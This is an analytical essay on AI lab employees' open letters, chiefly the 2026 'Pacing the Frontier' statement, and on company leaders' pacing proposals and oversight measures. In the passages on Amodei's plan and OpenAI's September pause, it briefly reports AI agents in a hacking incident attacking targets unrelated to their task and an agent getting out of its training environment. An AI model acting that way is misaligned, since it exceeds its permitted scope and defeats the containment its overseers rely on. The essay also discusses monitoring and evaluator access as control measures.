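|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, as one would expect from a letter about retaliation. Readers had to trust the organisers that those four existed and worked at OpenAI.

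The small number of signatures did not weaken the letter much, because it was largely testimony. If five former employees report that a company made its staff sign non-disparagement agreements, one copy of the contract is enough to prove it, and another thousand signatures would add little. The number of signatures matters more when a letter is meant to show what a profession thinks.

### The pacing count, from 1,134 to 1,324

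Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign the pacing statement. Most coverage named no organiser, but The Decoder reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise it.

A plain-text copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from July 28 contains 1,134 entries, of which 867 carry names and 267, or 24%, are anonymous. It breaks down by employer as follows:

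| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% |
| Google | 191 | 16.8% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% |
| All others | 18 | 1.6% |

"Employees of frontier AI companies" is a loose category. The *Pacing the Frontier* list includes recruiters, account executives, a labour economist, a lawyer and an engineer from the Meta division that makes headsets. It also includes a consultant to Anthropic and someone who works for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that is not a frontier company by any usual definition. Including these people is not improper, since a recruiter at OpenAI is an OpenAI employee, but a headline about "AI researchers" would be wrong for some of them.

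The statement's site does not describe how the organisers confirmed that signers worked where they claimed to. Large-scale fraud seems unlikely, because many signers repeated their support under their own names elsewhere, and an employer would have noticed if its chief scientist had been listed without signing. The anonymous entries are harder for an outsider to check, but a sceptic can leave them out and count only the 867 named signers.

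*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signers at launch. By July 29 the *Pacing the Frontier* site had 1,171 signers, and Zvi then counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the same day, Fortune reported more than 1,200. By August 2 the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. Articles usually give different totals because they were written at different times, not because one is wrong.

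About 86% of those 1,324 people had signed by the day of publication, so the organisers had evidently collected most of the names privately. Only 190 more signed over the next five days, despite worldwide coverage. This suggests support depended heavily on whom the organisers and their friends could reach inside each company.

### What share of the staff signed

On the evening of July 28, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided each company's number of signers by the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi published the results, which are the first four rows here. The last row leaves out Anthropic.

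| Company | Signers | LinkedIn headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |
| OpenAI, Google and DeepMind | 549 | 20,692 | 2.7% |

The combined share has to be calculated from the three companies' total signatures and total staff. Averaging their percentages gives 5.0%, which is too high because it gives Anthropic the same weight as two companies each nearly twice its size. Anthropic accounts for 21% of the three companies' staff but half of their signatures. Its employees were about three times as likely to have signed as OpenAI employees, and five times as likely as employees of Google or DeepMind.

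These figures are less precise than their decimal places imply. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count the same person twice. Marina Favaro's entry, for instance, reads "The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic". The plain-text copy from the same day has 533 Anthropic signers against Trask's 546, though some of that gap may come from people who signed between the two counts. The difference hardly matters here, since 533 would still give 9.6%.

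The headcounts are a bigger problem because LinkedIn users fill in their own profiles. The totals can include former employees and contractors who name the company as their employer, and they miss staff who have no profile. Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its listed headcount of 10,219 must refer to DeepMind or something close to it. But the 199 signers come from all over Google and include a security officer in its cloud business. If the headcount is right for DeepMind, the share of DeepMind staff who signed must be lower than 1.9%.

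LinkedIn totals also include sales, recruiting, legal and support staff, so they are a poor basis for claims about researchers. If, for example, 2,000 of the 5,567 people at Anthropic did technical work, and 450 of its 546 signers were among them, 22.5% of technical staff would have signed, more than twice Trask's figure. With 4,000 technical staff, the share would be about 11%. It is unclear from the list which estimate is closer, because many signers gave no job title, and the most common title, "Member of Technical Staff", covers a wide range of work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It is therefore fair to say that about 4% of employees at the three companies Trask counted signed, but not that 4% of AI researchers did.

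Later signatures cannot have changed Anthropic's share of signatories much. Even if all 190 people who signed between July 28 and August 2 worked at the company, its share would have reached only 13%.

### Seniority and who was missing

Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. The *Pacing the Frontier* site opens with the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic's chief executive also signed. The site lists its best-known signers first, so the names at the top are a poor guide to the other thousand or so.

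For this statement, a signer's job may matter more than their rank. The signers assert that the companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and some signers are in a good position to know. Nicholas Joseph runs pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic. He wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that the models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments, and that this had significantly increased the company's rate of progress. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, wrote that a year earlier he was still writing his own code, and that he now writes none. An account executive has as much right to ask for a government policy, but their signature adds little evidence about how automated the research is.

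Zvi called xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, the only lab conspicuously missing. Its absence is a little surprising because two of its co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, signed the extinction statement in 2023. The Center for AI Safety remarked in 2023 that Meta's leaders had not signed that statement, but Meta's chief scientist for AI and 61 colleagues signed the 2026 one.

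Part of that change comes from people changing jobs. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor and the pacing statement as a vice-president at Meta. Between the two statements, Anca Dragan moved from Berkeley to Google and John Schulman from OpenAI to Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei, Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba also signed both. Their 2026 signatures show continuing concern rather than a change of mind. Three of the seven people who signed the right-to-warn letter under their own names also signed in 2026: Nanda, still at Google, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, both former OpenAI employees who now work at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the 2024 letter, welcomed the new one but had left the industry and could not sign it.

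Only 18 of the 1,134 signers at launch worked outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most of those 18 were at other American companies. This is a weakness in a request for an international effort, because the list shows that many people in American labs would welcome coordination but gives almost no evidence about people in Chinese labs. The extinction statement was stronger in this respect, since its signers included professors at Chinese universities.

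According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the signers of the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence included six current staff members of Anthropic, four of OpenAI, five of Google DeepMind and none of Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese company Z.ai, also signed. Nine months later, 1,054 people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the pacing statement at launch, about 70 times the 15 staff members counted in 2025. The pacing statement's milder request must explain part of the difference. The events of the spring and summer of 2026 may also have contributed, as may colleagues passing the statement around inside the companies, but the two totals alone do not show how much each factor mattered.

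### How much a signature shows about belief

A signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believes when people without that belief would often have signed too.

A signature is stronger evidence of conviction when signing is risky, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one in 50 people who agreed with the right-to-warn letter would risk signing it, compared with one in 5,000 who disagreed. Those who agreed would then be 100 times as likely to sign. Now suppose that one in five people who strongly supported the pacing statement signed it, compared with one in 50 who were lukewarm. Strong supporters would be only ten times as likely to sign. In 2024, signers were criticising companies that could retaliate. In 2026, some of the signers' own bosses had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the request. Some employees may even have felt that they were expected to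 sign. Signing must still have carried some risk, since 267 people kept their names off the list.

In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred signers whose email addresses they could find, and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses (26%). They spoke to 21 of the respondents, and the rest filled in a form. The group included retired professors, law scholars and company heads, and spanned five continents.

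Almost none of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed had expected one. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Few agreed with most of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

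Most had signed to get somebody's attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would help companies justify being cautious. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave predictably in new situations, would have been content if the public noticed the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

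Their worries differed just as much. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, feared extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build models beyond GPT-4. A large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic outlook. Others talked to Struckman and Kupiec about propaganda, fraud, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, badly paid content moderators in Kenya, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most states. But they agreed that AI was moving too fast and that it should not be left to the free market alone.

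The study is useful, but it cannot support a claim about all the signers. The 37 respondents are about 0.1% of the published list, and Struckman and Kupiec described their sample as exceptionally small and biased. The Future of Life Institute had personally invited many of the early signers, whereas most of the later ones found the web form on their own and may have agreed with the text more fully. The interviews also took place about a month after publication, when it was fairly clear that no lab would pause. By the end of April, people who had hoped for a pause in March may have remembered being more sceptical than they were.

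The people who did not reply could change the result too. The students did not say exactly how many had hoped for a pause, so suppose two of the 37 had. The share among all 143 would then be 1% if none of the 106 people who did not reply had hoped for one, and 76% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but with a response rate of 26%, the replies alone establish little about the whole group. It is safer to conclude that a good number of respected early signers did not believe in the letter's central demand, so it is wrong to count every signature as a vote for a pause.

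### The reasons pacing signers gave

The 2026 signers' public comments show that they disagree. The statement's site let signers add comments, and 70 people, about 6% of the total, had done so by the end of the first day. Others explained themselves on social media.

The signatories disagree most about whether AI development is already too fast. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and wanted only the option to slow down. Song called pacing a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure that the world may never need. She signed because she thought nobody could safely invent it in the middle of a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult and thought that a careless attempt could do more harm than good. Song and Sawyer support the statement as a way to plan ahead, so they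 could later oppose using the tools without contradicting themselves.

David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was nothing to lose from slowing down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI saw the world racing towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, and compared the explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic who signed the same three-paragraph statement as Song, called what the industry is doing "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

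Drake Thomas of Anthropic put a 40% chance on an outcome about as bad as extinction and 30% on a future with some good in it but less than 5% of the value it could have had, leaving 30% for anything better. In the same comment, which Zvi reproduced, Thomas warned that these figures were very approximate and changed from day to day. He also listed what he would do with extra time, including developing better methods for seeing inside models, independent auditors with real practice at overseeing the companies, and stronger defences against biological threats. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought the most likely outcomes were good but the risk of catastrophe was still high enough to prepare for.

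Schulman had a different kind of reason for signing, to help create common knowledge, and it didn't require him to think catastrophe likely. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, made the same argument more explicitly, saying that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various labs can see that all the others also want to slow down. This is a good reason to sign early and publicly, but outsiders have reason to be careful in interpreting the signatures, because people who want to create an impression of consensus have some incentive to overlook their doubts about the wording.

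Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. In comments that Zvi collected, Ball added that a mechanism covering only the United States and China would be enough at first. Other signers saw China differently. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had shown a wish to cooperate on safety and that Americans should work with it.

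Some signers were wary of the government they were appealing to. The Decoder concluded from the comments that signing did not mean agreement, citing Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who was unsure what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive". His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his endorsement conflicted because he feared both regulation written to suit big companies and what any government might do with such powerful technology. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines objected that many pause proposals would put control of AI into a few hands, and signed hoping for a better design. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic, in contrast, wanted binding regulation immediately.

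A few comments do not fit the usual idea of a slowdown. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down means the industry should shift more of its effort to safety, not do less research and development. Lauren Deason, who works on evaluations at Meta, supported international cooperation partly to find out what "pacing" would mean.

These comments show the range of opinion among the signers, but not how common each opinion is. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and employees writing publicly under their own names have their careers to consider, even though the site labels the comments as personal. So neither the comments by Gao and Edwards-Appell nor the more relaxed ones by Song and Sawyer can be taken to represent the more than 1,000 signers.

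### The people who did not sign

By the evening of July 28, about nine in ten Anthropic employees and 29 in 30 OpenAI employees had not signed. Opposition is only one of many reasons not to sign. Some may never have seen the text, or may avoid public petitions. Foreign staff may worry about their visas. Some people surely thought the statement went too far, and others, like Nate Soares outside the labs, probably found it too weak.

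The signatures alone show only the minimum level of support. At Anthropic, where 10% signed, actual support could be anywhere from 10% to nearly everyone, and another hundred names would barely narrow that range. An anonymous survey of a random sample would give a much better estimate. With 400 replies, its margin of error would be about five percentage points, provided that the people who declined to answer didn't differ systematically from those who replied.

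## What the heads of the AI companies did

Whether a chief executive signed an AI letter, whether the company supports it, and whether the company will slow down are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A news report can move from the first to the last within a paragraph without that evidence.

A personal signature commits only the signer's reputation, and a reader can confirm it from the list itself rather than from an article about the list. A company endorsement, made in the company's own name, is worth more because critics can later compare it with the company's lobbying. Help with the drafting suggests that the text stays within what the company was willing to accept, but outsiders usually learn of such help only if someone involved mentions it. To credit a letter with a change in conduct, such as starting a training run later than planned, a reader needs a date and some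 reason to think the company would otherwise have acted differently.

| Letter | Signatures of company heads | Company endorsement | Drafting help | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Elon Musk; not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei | None from the leading labs | None known | None announced |
| Extinction statement (2023) | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei | None on the statement | None known | None requested |
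| Right-to-warn letter (2024) | None | None; OpenAI defended its existing channels | None known | Contract changes at OpenAI, begun before the letter |
| Employee letter on SB 1047 (2024) | None | None; OpenAI opposed the bill | None known | None |
| Pacing statement (2026) | Amodei; almost certainly not Altman or Hassabis | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI researchers, according to Axios | None requested; both companies later announced delays |

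### Signatures and conduct in 2023

Musk signed the pause letter, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who headed the three labs closest to the frontier, did not sign it.

On March 9, 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date, Musk incorporated an AI company in Nevada. He launched it publicly as xAI in July, within the six months that he had asked others to pause. This did not break the letter's terms, which covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had nothing near that level. But a pause on the most powerful systems would help a new company catch up, so his signature is weak evidence that he was willing to give anything up.

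Altman answered the letter at an MIT event on April 13. He agreed that more capable models called for more caution, but said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". That criticism was fair, given how badly the GPT-4 threshold worked. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI's own timetable therefore roughly matched what the letter asked for, though the company had not agreed to a pause. Anthropic, meanwhile, was telling investors that it planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained that April.

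Two months after the pause letter, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement without having changed their minds about a pause. The one-sentence statement requires no action, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

OpenAI's leaders had been more specific eight days earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and wanted people around the world to decide democratically on their bounds, though they admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. They also suggested an agreed limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year. This amounted to pacing, three years before the pacing statement, but OpenAI did not adopt such a limit for itself.

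### Employees against their employers in 2024

The right-to-warn letter was a complaint about the companies, so nobody would expect their heads to sign it. How they answered is more informative.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems, and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff and to its new safety committee. This met the signers' demands only in part, because OpenAI ran both itself and the signers wanted a channel that also reached people outside the company.

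Altman had written about the contracts separately in May. He said he was embarrassed by a provision that let OpenAI cancel departing employees' vested equity, that he had not known about it, and that the company had never used it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. He may well have signed them without reading them closely, but a leader's own account of company policy needs to be checked against the documents.

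California's bill SB 1047 was a better test of what the companies would accept. Under the bill, developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state's attorney general could have sued over serious harm. On September 9, 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. They argued that it was feasible and appropriate for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

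OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill in August, arguing that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government and that a state law could drive engineers out of California. Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, two of the former employees behind the right-to-warn letter, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. After amendments that Anthropic had asked for, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

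The SB 1047 letter is less famous than the other four, but it may be the most useful for judging companies. It asked for a specific law that had to be decided on by a set date, so a company could not agree in general and leave the details for later.

### Who stood behind the pacing statement

Amodei signed the pacing statement, but Altman and Hassabis almost certainly did not. The *Pacing the Frontier* website lists its best-known signers first. Amodei is seventh, and neither Altman nor Hassabis is in the first twenty. Stephanie Chan, one of the Google signers, wrote in her comment that prominent leaders including Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down, which would be an odd way to describe a fellow signer. Altman, speaking to reporters the next day, talked about OpenAI's help with the wording and his conversations with the White House. Either man could have signed anonymously,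 but a chief executive would gain very little by doing so.

The coverage can mislead readers about which company heads signed. The Next Web wrote that the signers included "CEOs" but named only Amodei. The photograph above Nolan's report in Fortune shows Altman and Hassabis with President Trump, but her text lists neither executive as a signer.

OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the statement. Google does not seem to have endorsed or rejected it as a company, though many of its employees signed. The Next Web noted that Hassabis wanted a body that would review models before launch, but that was his own policy proposal and does not show that Google supported the statement.

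Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg told the New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta had also just backed a different open letter, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and others, which promoted openly released models as the path to safety. Zhao's signature is good evidence of his own views, but Zuckerberg's remarks and the other letter are a better guide to Meta's position.

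OpenAI's role is the hardest to classify. The company endorsed the text, its researchers helped with the wording, and its chief scientist signed, but Altman, its chief executive, apparently did not. He told Axios and other reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, so the company was privately lobbying the government that the signers were publicly petitioning. He also said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was a real change in conduct, but by his account the statement did not cause it.

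### Amodei's plan of September 2026

About seven weeks after signing, Amodei set out what he thought pacing should involve in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and gave two reasons for having changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

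His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can be legally difficult.
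3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The other two steps depend on other people. Amodei presented the evaluators as the key to verification, since rivals have no reason to trust a company's word that it has slowed down.

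He also explained why he thought a pause "made little sense" in 2023. His question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment (whether a model's goals match what its developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the failures researchers need to study, and he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

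Amodei's objection is a good argument about technical research. It is weaker against the pause letter as a whole, because the signers also wanted the time for new regulators, outside audits and the tracking of large computing clusters. People can work out how to count chips without a deceptive model. They could have started in 2023 on some of the governance tools that the pacing signers found missing in 2026. Six months would not have been enough to finish those tools, but the objection does not show that the time would have been useless.

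### Two essays on November 30

On November 30 Amodei published a sequel, and Altman and Brockman published their own proposal later the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei moved from a plan to an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of their models. As Constantin (2026) explained in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, they would have to do so each time they start to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and not only before they sell it.
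2. Testing and auditing check what the companies report.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law provides for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The newest idea is the speed limit Amodei suggested, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new frontier model to improve the next ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. He called the shorter wait an experiment that might be extended.

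A 14-day wait slows a company only slightly, because it can keep working with its previous model in the meantime. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old model would take 9.3 days (14/1.5) with the new one, so the company loses less than five days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 30. The wait matters more if AI ever starts to build its successors very quickly, because each new model would have to wait before helping to build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations of models a year, however good they become, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

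Anthropic announced larger changes alongside the wait. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. It held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, he was giving up about half of such a lead. Constantin noted that, a day earlier, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

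The other essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, focuses instead on how far AI should be allowed to exceed people. Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this.

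The proposal leaves out most of what a lab would need to follow it. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent got out of its training environment, and said this had "a real competitive cost". In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) compared this pause with Anthropic's delay. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong, while Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision.

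### Perplexity as a speedometer

Any limit on capability needs a unit of measurement, which the pacing statement does not provide. A week before the Altman–Brockman essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

As a model processes a text, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation before each word or piece of a word. Its perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the continuations that came next. If a model gave the next four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and researchers often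 use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included Anthropic's loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Labs rarely disclose such data, so the exchange was a small act of cooperation between rivals.

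Kaplan considered loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thought it much less suitable as the basis for a limit. Loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and feedback to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Loss therefore misses much of what makes current models capable. He also thought labs could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

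That last problem is serious, because a lab that had reached the limit could leave its pretraining alone, spend all its spare computing power on reinforcement learning, and keep producing better AI researchers with the same official score. The pause letter's GPT-4 threshold had a similar flaw. A limit would also give companies, which normally want high benchmark scores, a reason to seek low ones. A lab could, for example, leave the kind of text that appears in the test out of its training data. A workable limit would probably have to combine several measures, and somebody outside the labs would have to run the tests.

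### What binds a company now

By early December 2026 the leaders had made so many announcements that it was hard to tell rules from promises and promises from ideas.

| Measure | Who it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and reports on each frontier model | Frontier developers | Law in California and New York |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Voluntary, begun |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic | Voluntary, experimental |
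| Pretraining delay until at least January | Anthropic | Voluntary, temporary |
| Regular risk reports and independent evaluation | All frontier developers | Proposed |
| 60-to-90-day wait | All frontier developers | Proposed |
| Federal law on Amodei's five principles | All frontier developers | Proposed |
| Limits on superintelligence, measured by perplexity | All frontier labs | Proposed, without a figure |

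Only the measures in the top row are compulsory. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* confirms that the two state laws already require a developer to publish how it evaluates catastrophic risks, along with reports on its models' capabilities and dangers. A company could meet these disclosure requirements and still develop AI as fast as it liked.

Amodei thinks voluntary steps can spread without a law, through what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked this mechanism but suspected that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objected that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race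 to the top, which puts pressure on its rivals to join both races.

Of the voluntary steps, the embedded evaluators have the most evidence behind them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promised evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. The evaluators were to monitor, among other things, how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR then found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

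Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they rested on redacted material. Still, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the evidence behind it, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

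### Do the leaders want rules that keep rivals out?

Since 2023, critics have accused AI leaders of exaggerating the danger to get regulation that large companies can afford and smaller competitors cannot. In October 2023 Yann LeCun named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as people trying to capture the regulators of their own industry. LeCun's employer, Meta, had its own interest in the matter because it was giving its models away. Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's remarks. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's Brain research team, thought that big companies were using the fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models. In July 2026 critics made the same accusation against the pacing statement, calling it a moat around the incumbents.

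The companies' main reply is that they want to exempt small developers. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* records that Altman and his colleagues opposed licences or audits for less powerful AI in May 2023. Amodei has repeatedly argued for sparing younger companies that do not work at the frontier, as the legal-affairs site Lawfare noted. An exemption answers the charge for a start-up that builds a medical chatbot, but it does less for a company that wants to compete with Anthropic, which would face the full set of rules just as it became a serious competitor.

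The companies' responses to specific proposed rules are better evidence than their essays. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. If it had simply wanted expensive regulation to shut out rivals, the bill should have suited it fairly well, since the $100 million threshold exempted nearly everyone except large companies. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI law while Altman was touring the world to call for regulation. In 2026 Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments have not yet required, including a policy for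 reporting serious incidents publicly.

This record fits the accusation that OpenAI has tended to support regulation when it was general and distant, and to resist it when it was specific and close, better than it fits the accusation about moats. The same pattern can appear without any lobbying. In September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

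Anthropic is a harder case. Several of its proposals would oblige competitors to do what it already does, which would place little burden on Anthropic itself. But the waiting period would slow it more than most companies. By the same arithmetic as before, a company whose new model makes research 1.5 times as fast loses 30 days to a 90-day wait, while one whose new model makes research 1.1 times as fast loses about eight. The company that has automated the most research loses the most time, and by METR's evidence Anthropic has automated a lot. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the rules. An incumbent seeking protection from competition would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Anthropic has not yet had to follow any of these proposals as law, though,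 and its lobbying on an actual federal bill will be a better test than Amodei's essays.

A rule can be good even if its backers are proven to have a selfish motive, as with seat-belt laws, which benefit seat-belt manufacturers. The motive is still a reason to read the details closely, especially the thresholds and exemptions, where a company can most easily help itself.

### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not set its own pace, whatever its leaders intend. He was willing to believe that Amodei means what he writes, but he thought that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. Karpf wrote that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay selling shares to the public. Altman and Musk had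 both responded favourably to the September plan, which is some reason to doubt that it would restrain them.

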